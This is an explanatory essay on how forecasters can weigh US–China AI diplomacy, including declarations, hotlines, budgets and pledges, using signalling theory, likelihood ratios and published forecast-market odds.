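# Telling costly signals from cheap talk when tracking AI diplomacy

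## What a forecaster of AI agreements is trying to infer

Since 2023 governments have signed declarations, founded testing institutes and opened talks about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Forecasters use these acts to estimate how likely the United States and China are to agree to real limits on the technology, which they have not yet done. The evidence often conflicts, so forecasters must decide which facts should move a forecast more. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The same month the US government's AI testing centre had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

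A forecaster can test any act by any government by asking whether a government with no intention of accepting limits would have done the same thing. To apply this test, the forecaster needs an exact description of the event to predict and a way to measure how much an act reveals about that event.

### The meetings in order

Most of the evidence comes from a run of multinational summits and from talks between Washington and Beijing.

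- November 2023: the UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments issue the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May, a date given in the background to Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026). Later that month South Korea and the UK host the second summit, in Seoul.
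- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans, and not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as reported in GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth, in New Delhi.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Analysts at a Washington think tank, in CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), expected this to be the first of four meetings between the two men that year.
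- September 2026: Xi visits Washington. The White House announces a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as set out in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen, the occasion for Bessent's report.

### What counts as an agreement

The event to forecast is a *substantive agreement* before 1 January 2029. It must include both the United States and China, and it must limit or verify some advanced AI activity that at least one of them would otherwise carry out. The last condition rules out promises that change nothing, such as a promise never to let software start a major operation alone if neither army ever planned to. The deadline matches that of a question on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, so there is a public estimate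 to start from.

If "agreement" is defined loosely enough to include a communiqué, the event has already happened and its probability is 100%. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) printed the September announcements of the White House and the Chinese State Council together. The wording is nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

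A hotline is harder to classify. The US and China agreed in September to set one up, so a question about whether they would agree resolves "yes", but a question about whether a hotline is operating does not yet. The announcement gave no format, responsible institutions or procedures, according to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026). Even a working hotline would fall short of a substantive agreement, because a government can use it without restricting its own AI development.

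The most complete proposal for a verified limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argues that AI more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training, restricts dangerous research and checks that members comply. A substantive agreement could be much narrower. A single cap on one kind of system would qualify, provided it stopped something that one side would otherwise have done.

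The Brookings proposal *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* uses the term "mutual understandings" for a category between talk and treaty. The 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons is an example, because both presidents affirmed the same principle but neither made a formal commitment.

Published forecasts vary with the wording of the question. In June 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) before 2029. In July, Metaculus' question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* stood at 35%. That organisation needs only three members from the G7 group of rich democracies, and it could open without China and without limiting anything.

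Small differences in what a question asks matter too. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 17% for 2030, 26% for 2035 and 36% for 2040. An older copy of a nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asked whether both countries would have *signed* such a treaty, and stood at 35%, 58% and 70%. A country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, but that hardly explains why these figures are about twice as high. Different forecasters or timing probably account for some of the gap, but the numbers don't show how much.

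The same problem arises outside AI. On 5 November 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2027 at about 44%, while a separate contract on a ceasefire "agreement" by the same date traded near 70%. The Rio Times' *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%* (2026) gives both prices and notes that it did not compare the contracts' rules line by line. Still, it makes sense that the agreement contract traded higher, since armies can keep firing after their governments sign.

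Resolution rules can also exclude the event a forecaster cares about. On Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with play money, an AI treaty counts in *What will happen in 2026* only if at least three countries sign it and it is legally binding. That rule rightly excludes the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but it would also exclude a binding treaty between the United States and China alone. Traders gave a 23% chance before 2034 to Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium*, which requires an agreement that halts frontier development above some threshold and carries serious enforcement. That is far stricter than a substantive agreement, and the deadline is five years later, so neither probability is much help in estimating the other.

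The Manifold question about a shared US–China safety benchmark is the best model for strict wording. It requires the two governments to name a particular set of tests, or to commit to developing one and specify its thresholds or method, so a promise to "work toward safety" does not count. Nearly identical statements that both governments publish within 24 hours count as a joint statement. The September announcements might therefore have qualified as a joint statement, but they would not have met the requirement on tests.

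### Signals and types

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a government would accept and keep real limits on AI. In signalling theory, a branch of economics and game theory, this hidden trait is the government's *type*. A government that would accept and keep such limits is called sincere, and one that would not is called insincere. "Insincere" does not imply lying here, since such a government may want fewer accidents and mean everything it says about them.

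A *signal* is an observable action or statement that others use to infer a government's type. It *separates* when only sincere governments send it and *pools* when insincere governments send it too, in which case an observer learns nothing about which kind of government sent it.

Whether a signal separates depends on who can afford it. Let *B* be what a government gains if others believe it is sincere, and let the signal cost a sincere government *c*ₛ and an insincere one *c*ᵢ. The signal separates when

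*c*ₛ < *B* < *c*ᵢ.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to open its data centres to foreign inspectors. To use invented numbers, a sincere government would lose 2 units from inconvenience and leaked secrets, while an insincere one would lose 10 because the inspectors would find the training run it meant to hide. If being believed is worth 5 units, the sincere government lets the inspectors in and the insincere one refuses.

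Now suppose the act costs both kinds of government 3 units. Both still gain from it, so both do it, and a forecaster can't use it to tell them apart. A high cost therefore doesn't make an act informative by itself. The cost has to be higher for the government that does not mean to keep its word.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker can make and later go back on without losing anything. Most communiqués come close to this. Cheap talk can still be informative when interests overlap. Two drivers at a narrow bridge believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a collision. Similarly, governments that would never accept a limit on their AI laboratories could still exchange honest messages over an incident hotline. The hotline would be useful in a crisis, but it is a poor guide to the chance that they will agree to limits.

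Some people openly advocate talks that would set no limits on AI. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a US think tank that favours free markets, supports talking to Beijing, setting up crisis-management channels and building consensus on military AI, on the ground that none of this would constrain American AI development. It opposes any move toward enforceable limits. An administration that followed this advice would hold talks and open a hotline, but so would one that hoped to negotiate a cap on training, and in the first months the two would look alike from outside.

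### The likelihood ratio

Few signals separate or pool completely, and the *likelihood ratio* measures where the rest fall in between. It is the probability of an observation if an agreement is coming, divided by the probability of the same observation if none is.

As an everyday example, suppose a friend in another city may visit this summer, and experience suggests a one in five chance that she will. She writes that "we must see each other soon". Perhaps 90% of friends who end up visiting write something like this, but so do 80% of those who don't, so the message is only about 1.1 times as likely (90/80) from a friend who will visit as from one who won't. Now suppose she instead buys a nonrefundable train ticket. Perhaps 60% of eventual visitors buy one this early, compared with 2% of the others, which makes the purchase 30 times as likely from a friend who will visit.

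A forecaster updates a forecast by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. One chance in five is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The message raises those odds to 0.28, a probability of 22%, while the ticket alone would raise them to 7.5, a probability of 88%. An observation with a ratio of 1.1 would raise the 9% probability of a US–China limit to about 10%.

Forecasters tend to estimate the numerator of the ratio and forget the denominator. R Street warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. That is a fair point about how treaties start, but a forecaster also has to know how often governments talk and then agree on nothing. The more common that is, the closer the ratio falls to 1. The ratio can also drop below 1. If governments on the way to an agreement usually hire inspectors, a long stretch without such hiring is evidence against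 an agreement.

A signal about a government's type, such as whether it is sincere, is also weaker evidence about whether an agreement will follow than about the type itself. Suppose an act proved that Washington was sincere, while the chance that Beijing was sincere was 30%. The probability of an agreement that binds both could then be at most 30%, and in practice it would be lower, because two sincere governments can still fail to agree on terms before 2029.

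Departments within a government also sometimes disagree. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent played down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, after voicing those differences himself. In such cases, an act by one department may reveal little about what the president would sign.

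### Willingness, capacity and concern

An observation may be evidence of whether a government is willing to accept limits on AI, whether it has the technical capacity to carry them out, or whether people in the country worry about AI risk. Forecasters easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, which usually makes an agreement look closer than it is.

Budgets are the most common case. When a government pays for people who can test advanced models, it gains capacity, and the spending suggests that somebody in power is concerned. But the government may not want limits on AI. The same testers can find weaknesses in a rival's models, protect government networks or help domestic firms win customers who want safe products. An insincere government has good reasons to want all of that, so even heavy spending doesn't distinguish it from a sincere one.

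Even willing governments cannot deliver much without capacity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the United States nor China has a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began to build a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, at least seven ministries and agencies, the army and a newer technical network all have a stake. To cooperate, both sides would need institutions that can define risk thresholds, measure capabilities and speak with authority. The two governments are trying to put guardrails around the technology without such institutions.

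Capacity can also arrive long before willingness. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, an older forecast of whether a US–China agreement on AI training could come in time, includes the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which existed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty it now helps to verify. A new testing institute could therefore precede a treaty by ten years, or no treaty might follow at all.

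That forecast also uses researcher Oliver Guest's idea of a "risk awareness moment", the point after which policymakers are so worried that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". Guest estimated that an agreement would take about four years to negotiate from that point. The forecast's author first guessed one to two years, then deferred to Guest, and allowed another six to twelve months before oversight worked in practice. The difference matters for a 2029 deadline. If the moment came at the end of 2026, the shorter estimate would put the agreement in 2027 or 2028, but Guest's would put it at the end of 2030, too late to count. A forecaster could therefore be right that concern is rising and still be wrong to expect an agreement by the deadline.

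The people who are concerned about AI may also not be the ones who must be willing to sign an agreement. One VOA report quoted both Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, and President Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Ansari's alarm is evidence about American politics, but Trump would have to sign the agreement.

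Of the two facts from November 2026, Bessent's report concerns willingness and the vacancy mainly concerns capacity. A government opposed to limits could have given the same assurance, so the report's ratio is probably only a little above 1. The vacancy lowers the odds because checks on AI systems need people to run them. The reduction should be small, since a government can fill a post in a few weeks once it wants to, but it should be larger if the post stays empty while the two governments claim to be negotiating limits.

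## Sorting actions by how and when they cost the sender

An act shows that a government is sincere only if an insincere government would find it too costly to copy. Economists first worked out this condition for job applicants, and political scientists later applied it to crises between states. Political scientists sort the costs by when a government incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

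### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job, but it takes the less productive applicants twice as much money and effort.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching it raises an applicant's wage by 1. Getting there costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. The less productive applicant stays away if *y* is more than 1, and the more productive one enrols if *y*/2 is less than 1. Education therefore separates the two groups whenever

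1 < *y* < 2.

If *y* were 0.8 everyone would enrol, and if it were 2.5 nobody would, so in either case the employer would learn nothing. Enrolment is informative under the same condition, *c*ₛ < *B* < *c*ᵢ, with a higher wage in place of diplomatic trust.

Spence's applicants need not think of themselves as signalling, since they enrol because it pays. A forecaster can likewise learn from hiring or spending that no official meant as a message. Spence also noted that a characteristic may be informative for some jobs but not others. Similarly, a government that let foreigners inspect its military AI might reveal a lot about whether it would limit weapons, but very little about whether it would cap the training of commercial models.

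Education can bring returns besides higher wages, such as enjoyment or status, and Spence counts these too. They lower the net cost of the signal, and if they are large enough, everyone sends it. Much government spending on AI, including the UK's spending on its AI institute, has side benefits of this kind.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal to another state costly. One is to pay a *sunk cost* at the outset, such as the unrecoverable expense of mobilising troops. The other is to *tie hands* by making a commitment that carries no penalty if kept but brings *audience costs* if broken. These are the penalties that voters, legislators, allies or other onlookers impose for breaking a public commitment.

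Suppose a programme to test advanced AI models costs a government 8 units. Credibility is worth 12 units to a sincere government, which wants a lasting agreement, and 4 to an insincere one, which wants a few months of goodwill, so only the sincere government funds the programme. But if the programme also brings 6 units of domestic benefit, such as better protection for government networks, its net cost falls to 2 and both governments fund it.

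Suppose two governments can each tie their hands with a public pledge. Breaking the pledge costs 10 units, and credibility is worth 5 to either government. The sincere government expects to break the pledge 10% of the time, perhaps in an emergency, so its expected cost is 1. The insincere government expects to break it 80% of the time, so its expected cost is 8. Only the sincere government makes the pledge, because only its expected cost is below 5. If half of all breaches go unnoticed, however, the expected costs fall to 0.5 and 4, and both governments make the pledge.

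| Act | Net gain if sincere | Net gain if insincere | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme with no side benefit | 12 − 8 = 4 | 4 − 8 = −4 | Sincere only |
| Programme with a domestic benefit of 6 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Both |
| Pledge, every breach noticed | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Sincere only |
| Pledge, half of breaches noticed | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Both |

With these numbers, the pledge distinguishes the two governments only if more than 62.5% of breaches are discovered. Better monitoring could therefore make a pledge informative even if its wording stays the same.

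Fearon built a game-theoretic model of each kind of signal. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a costly signal and then back down when challenged. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) explains why this holds for tied hands. A leader who will fight loses nothing by making the strongest possible commitment, so opponents take a limited commitment as a sign of weakness. A bluffer would therefore have to make the strongest commitment too, and risk suffering its full consequences.

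Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because they bear a sunk cost whatever happens but are penalized for a commitment only if they break it. But tying hands creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made it harder to back down is more likely to fight if the opponent does not yield. A public pledge to respect a cap on AI training would carry a comparable risk, since a government might feel bound to keep it even after a rival began to cheat.

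Real leaders do seem to bluff sometimes, which Fearon counted as a puzzle for his model. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) presents a model in which one action can both sink costs and tie hands, and bluffing is possible in equilibrium. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, so it sinks costs. It also ties hands, because it makes victory more likely and so raises the value of fighting relative to backing down. In the model, if striking first gives no advantage, a state that mobilises twice as much as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time.

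Many acts in AI policy impose a cost now and also change later costs. For example, a government that trains inspectors spends money at once and makes a future agreement cheaper to carry out. Fearon's result that leaders do not bluff comes from models that each include only one kind of cost, so it may not hold for these mixed acts.

### Installment and reducible costs

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in two ways. A government incurs a sunk cost at the start, regardless of what it does next. With tied hands, it incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that timing and conditionality can combine in two other ways.

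An *installment cost* is one the government will have to pay in the future whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost, but guarding and staffing the base for decades is an installment cost. Quek estimates that one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to run. The Pentagon put the total cost of building the specialised infrastructure inside existing airbases at $384 million.

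A government that has only announced a base or a multi-year AI budget has not sunk any costs yet. It has promised to pay later and can cancel the remaining payments. Quek notes that such installment costs may need tied hands to support them. A contract with cancellation penalties would be one way to tie the government's hands.

A *reducible cost* is one that a government pays at the start but can later offset by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money now but reduce a state's losses if it goes on to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev saw the report just before he wrote his letter of 26 October 1962 proposing a settlement. Alerting hospitals costs little, but few governments would bother if they were sure there would be no war. The same batch of intelligence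 included a higher alert level for US forces and a leak that an intervention in Cuba was close, so the effect of the hospital order is hard to isolate.

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited on 5 and 6 December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant to one mechanism and one level of cost: 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the sunk-cost experiment, for example, X had paid the cost and could not recover it. In the reducible-cost experiment, X would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat and nothing if it did not. Participants then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average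 scores were:

| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs raised credibility at both steps, from no cost to low and from low to high. Sunk costs and tied hands raised it when the cost was high, but a low cost was no more convincing than none. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. For installment costs, a high cost was more convincing than a low one (p = 0.040), but its difference from no cost was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Quek attributes this to people discounting future costs.

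The scores are better for comparing cost levels within a mechanism than for comparing mechanisms. At zero cost, the four threats were identical in substance but scored from 3.11 to 4.45, so their wording probably affected the scores. Even so, raising the cost from zero to high added 1.84 points for reducible costs, compared with 0.85 for sunk costs, which had the next largest gain.

These experiments also measured whether people believe a signal, and people can be wrong. In an earlier signalling game by Quek, in which participants had incentives to play well, those with high resolve were more likely to sink costs. The signal was therefore informative, but their opponents ignored it, giving way just as often without it as with it. A forecaster who pays attention to costs may therefore do better than the average observer.

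### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Country X wanted to look willing to fight, but in talks about AI limits, governments mostly need to show that they will hold back, which political scientists call *reassurance*. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, though not impossible, mainly because of what it costs an honest government.

A state that buys weapons to show resolve can use them if war comes, so the purchase is partly worthwhile in any case. But giving up weapons to show restraint makes even an entirely peaceful state more vulnerable, both to the state it wants to reassure and to third parties. Yoder finds this problem in nearly all the signals scholars have proposed for reassurance, including cuts in forces, arms control and economic interdependence. Arms control is a credible signal only if its terms favour the other side, because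 a hostile state would also accept terms that favoured itself. But a cautious, peaceful state is reluctant to accept terms that favour the other side.

In the earlier example of data-centre inspections, a sincere government accepted a cost of 2 units for credibility worth 5. Suppose the inspectors could also leak secrets to a hostile third country, raising the sincere government's cost to 6. It would then refuse inspections, as the insincere government does.

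A forecaster should therefore be careful about treating the absence of a costly signal as proof of bad faith, because a government that would accept limits on equal terms may still refuse to go first. The absence should count for more when the government also turned down a safe signal, such as an inspection method that protects secrets. Gestures that are easy for sincere governments to make are often easy for insincere ones too.

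Reassurance is also harder when power is shifting. A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found China's intentions hard to read in the early 2000s. Cooperating with American-led institutions made sense for China whether it liked those institutions or meant to overturn them. Either Washington or Beijing might expect to pull ahead in AI, so cooperation by either one is similarly weak evidence of its later intentions.

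An observer often cannot tell what motivates a conciliatory act. If a government pauses a large training run, it may be worried about safety, short of chips or hoping that a rival will slow down too. States in a territorial dispute gain by being honest about which issues matter most to them, because they want concessions on those issues. But a government with hostile goals that is trying to reassure others has an incentive to hide which issues matter to it, so it will attribute its unfriendly acts to something the other side doesn't much care about.

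### Costly signals in AI policy

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They examined signals about military AI, about AI that respects democratic values and about companies' release of large language models. Their examples include:

- for tied hands, national policy statements on AI, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models;
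- for sunk costs, licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities;
- for installment costs, sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres;
- for reducible costs, investment in models whose workings people can interpret, and participation in setting standards.

These examples are useful places to look, but an act's category alone isn't enough to judge how informative it is. A testing facility is a large sunk cost, but it is useful even without an agreement. A vote in a multilateral body ties a government's hands only if somebody would punish it for later acting against that vote. Accounting for chips looks like a stronger signal, but only if outsiders can see the records. The records could expose a secret training run, so sharing them would be riskiest for a government that planned one.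 A government that kept them to itself could use them to manage its own industry.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which a government pays even if it keeps its word. Readers who rely on it may overlook that a sunk cost gives a government no reason to keep its promise later. The cost can reveal only what the government wanted when it paid.

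This limitation is central to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance over all others, but a rival that feared such an advantage might start a war to prevent it.

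In that setting, sunk costs fail as signals of good faith, because an aggressive government has more to gain from credibility than a restrained one does. It can use the time to acquire the advantage and then exploit it. In the testing programme example, credibility was worth 12 to the sincere government and 4 to the insincere one. If those values were reversed, only the insincere government would pay the programme's cost of 8, and a forecaster who took the expense as proof of good faith would mistake the insincere government for a sincere one. Installment costs have the same weakness, because an aggressive government would accept future costs in exchange for dominance.

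Tied-hands signals are not much more reliable in this scenario. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country benefits, and a dominant state would have less reason to care what other states think. In the pledge example, the penalty for breaking the pledge was 10 units, so a government that expected to gain 100 by breaking it would sign and later accept the penalty.

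Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it showed restraint. The escrow would reward a state for holding back, unlike Quek's shelters, which make fighting less costly. The deposit would still have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and no government has much experience with such arrangements.

Patell and Guest also discuss making the forbidden act impossible, which they call a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries. Rivals would need to verify this for every known system, rule out secret ones, and know that today's systems could not help build less restrained successors. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably, so a convincing guarantee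 is a long way off.

A government's type can also change. A signal from one leader is weak evidence about the next, and even the same leader may become more aggressive as dominance becomes achievable. This matters for a forecast that ends on 1 January 2029, because the current US presidential term ends later that month. If Washington signed an agreement in 2028, Beijing would have to judge whether the next administration would keep it.

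These problems are worst when a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If the rival has doubts, Patell and Guest think that several modest measures together might reassure it enough to avoid war. A substantive agreement might also aim for much less than guaranteeing every country's survival. Cheating on a cap for one kind of system would probably gain a country less, so a smaller penalty could deter it.

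### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Tied hands work only if someone imposes the penalty for backing down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for such penalties in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. They chose cases that should have suited the theory, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, with its clear ultimatum. Even so, they could not find a clear case of what would have been the best evidence, a public that opposed using force before its leader made a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out.

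They give four reasons. Leaders usually keep their threats vague, so that nobody can prove they broke their word. Voters care more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether it matches what the leader said. Voters also care about national honour, but they do so whether or not their leader has made a threat. And authoritarian governments often don't realise that a democratic leader might lose support at home for backing down, so that risk does not impress them.

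Defenders of the theory have two main replies, which come from the political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Michael Tomz. Schultz argued that punishment is rare because leaders who fear audience costs avoid making threats they might not carry out. Tomz ran survey experiments in which Americans disapproved of leaders who made empty threats, even after he took their views on policy into account. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can observe what happens to those leaders. They also suspect that surveys draw more attention to a broken threat than ordinary news coverage would.

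Wolf, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that audience costs played a critical role in the fall of Ehud Olmert's government in Israel after it failed to deliver on its threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. It is hard to tell, however, whether voters were punishing the unfulfilled threats or the policy failure of a disappointing war. Wolf also mentions cases that point the other way. Americans largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" against chemical weapons in Syria, and the British and French publics welcomed the Munich agreement because it avoided war.

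All of this concerns threats. For promises of restraint, Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs are weaker than for threats or do not appear at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. The evidence is mixed, and a forecaster should start by assuming that the penalty for breaking a promise to a rival is small.

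There may be an exception when voters want the restraint for their own sake. If Americans supported a limit on AI because they feared accidents, a president who abandoned it could lose votes. On Snyder and Borghard's account, those voters would be defending a policy they liked and would not care much about the broken promise, so a forecaster could estimate the lost votes better from polls about the policy than from how solemnly the president promised to keep it.

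Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, objects more broadly that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Scholars have long described alliance treaties and small troop deployments as ways for the United States to give up its freedom to stay out. Reiter thinks this misdescribes the Cold War and the period since, and that states deliberately keep their commitments flexible.

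Yoder takes a different view, at least about threats, and regards tied hands as widely available to leaders who want to show resolve. The two views are partly compatible, since leaders can decline to use a signal that is available. Even if Reiter is right that leaders rarely tie their hands, a government that did so would send an unusually informative signal. Reiter's argument mainly affects how a forecaster should read the text of a commitment. If governments value their freedom to leave, most promises that look binding will contain an exit, such as an undefined term, an exception for national security or a right to withdraw at short notice. An exit doesn't make a promise uninformative, because a sincere government also wants protection against a rival that cheats. But an exit that can be used only after a proven violation is much less useful to an insincere government than one it can use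 at will.

### Five questions for sorting an act

Most actions combine several kinds of cost, so a forecaster should break an action into its parts before judging it. For example, a government might announce a ten-year programme to build equipment that could check whether foreign data centres stay within a cap on AI training.

1. What has the government already paid? On the day of the announcement it has paid almost nothing. The budget is a set of future installments that it could cancel, so the programme becomes more informative as the money is spent.
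2. What would the government gain from the act if there were never an agreement? If the equipment also helps to catch chip smugglers, the forecaster should subtract that benefit from the cost. The remainder may be small enough for an insincere government to pay.
3. What would it lose by breaking its commitment, and who would make it pay? A contract that awards damages to suppliers creates a definite cost. A minister's promise to "see this through" creates one only if somebody notices the cancellation, objects to it and has some power over the minister.
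4. Can the government recover the cost, and what must it do to recover it? Equipment that is useful only under a treaty pays off only if the government signs one, so buying it suggests that the government expects to sign. Equipment that it could sell to domestic companies pays off either way.
5. Would an insincere government pay more for the act, or gain less from it? The programme costs the same to both kinds of government, so it separates them only if the insincere one gains less. If the government also agreed to let foreigners use the equipment on its own data centres, the cost would be much higher for a government with a training run to hide.

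## Reading declarations, refusals and speeches

A government gives up almost nothing by signing a summit declaration, and few voters would punish it for ignoring the declaration afterwards. Such declarations therefore do badly on nearly every test for a costly signal. Forecasters still have reason to read them, because cheap talk can be informative when interests overlap.

### When costless statements inform

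Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high and is talking to an employer with a demanding job and an easy one. If able people find easy work boring and less able people find hard work stressful, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

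A speaker is *self-signaling* if it wants the listener to believe its claim only when the claim is true. A government that asks for a warning when a rival's AI system malfunctions probably wants one. A government's claim to take AI risks seriously is harder to interpret, because a government that planned to ignore those risks would also want others to believe the claim.

*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that talk can reveal everything when two sides have identical interests but achieves nothing when their interests are directly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the cases in between. The speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and those ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

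Suppose a government privately knows the strictest limit on AI it would accept, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt), with every value equally likely. A second government will base its own offer on its best guess of that value. The first wants to seem 10 points more willing than it is, to attract a better offer. An exact claim would be useless, since the first government would inflate it and the second would discount it. But the first government can still convey useful information by choosing between two vague messages, "fairly unwilling" for values from 0 to 30 and "fairly willing" for values from 30 to 100.

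The second government responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, 15 or 65. A government at 20 wants to be treated as a 30. Since 30 is closer to 15 than to 65, it admits to being fairly unwilling. A government at 40 wants to be treated as a 50, which is closer to 65, so it sends the other message. Neither gains by lying, because the false message would bring a response further from the one it wants.

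The number of messages that can work depends on how much the first government wants to exaggerate:

| Desired exaggeration | Ranges that messages can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 points | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | None |

The ranges are widest at the top, where governments want to appear. In this example, admitting reluctance narrows the possibilities more than professing goodwill does. The opposite would be true for a government that wanted to look reluctant, perhaps to drive a harder bargain or to please voters at home.

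Cheap talk can also fail when interests overlap. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well talk nonsense, which gives the listener reason to keep ignoring it. Farrell and Rabin consider this implausible among people who share a language. Listeners usually start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and a forecaster can do the same with a communiqué.

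A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker does best by keeping it once the listener believes it. Suppose two governments can each hold back their AI laboratories or race ahead. In this invented example, each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A promise to hold back is self-committing here because a government that expects the other to hold back gets 4 by keeping its promise and 3 by breaking it.

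The promise is still weak evidence, because even a government that has decided to race would make it, since it does better if the other holds back (3 instead of 2). If racing alone were worth 5, the promise would not be self-committing either. So how far a forecaster should trust talk of mutual restraint depends partly on how much each government thinks it would gain from a lead in AI.

### Reputation and the risk of asking for more

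Governments also talk to each other repeatedly. In *The Might of the Pen*, Sartori (2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk in a repeated game. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States therefore have a reason to be honest even when a particular lie would carry no direct penalty.

A government's incentive to tell the truth should be strongest when a lie would soon come to light and the government will need its credibility again. That is some reason to believe a ministry that promises to send experts to a meeting next month, but less reason to believe one that denies a secret training run, since the run might stay hidden for years.

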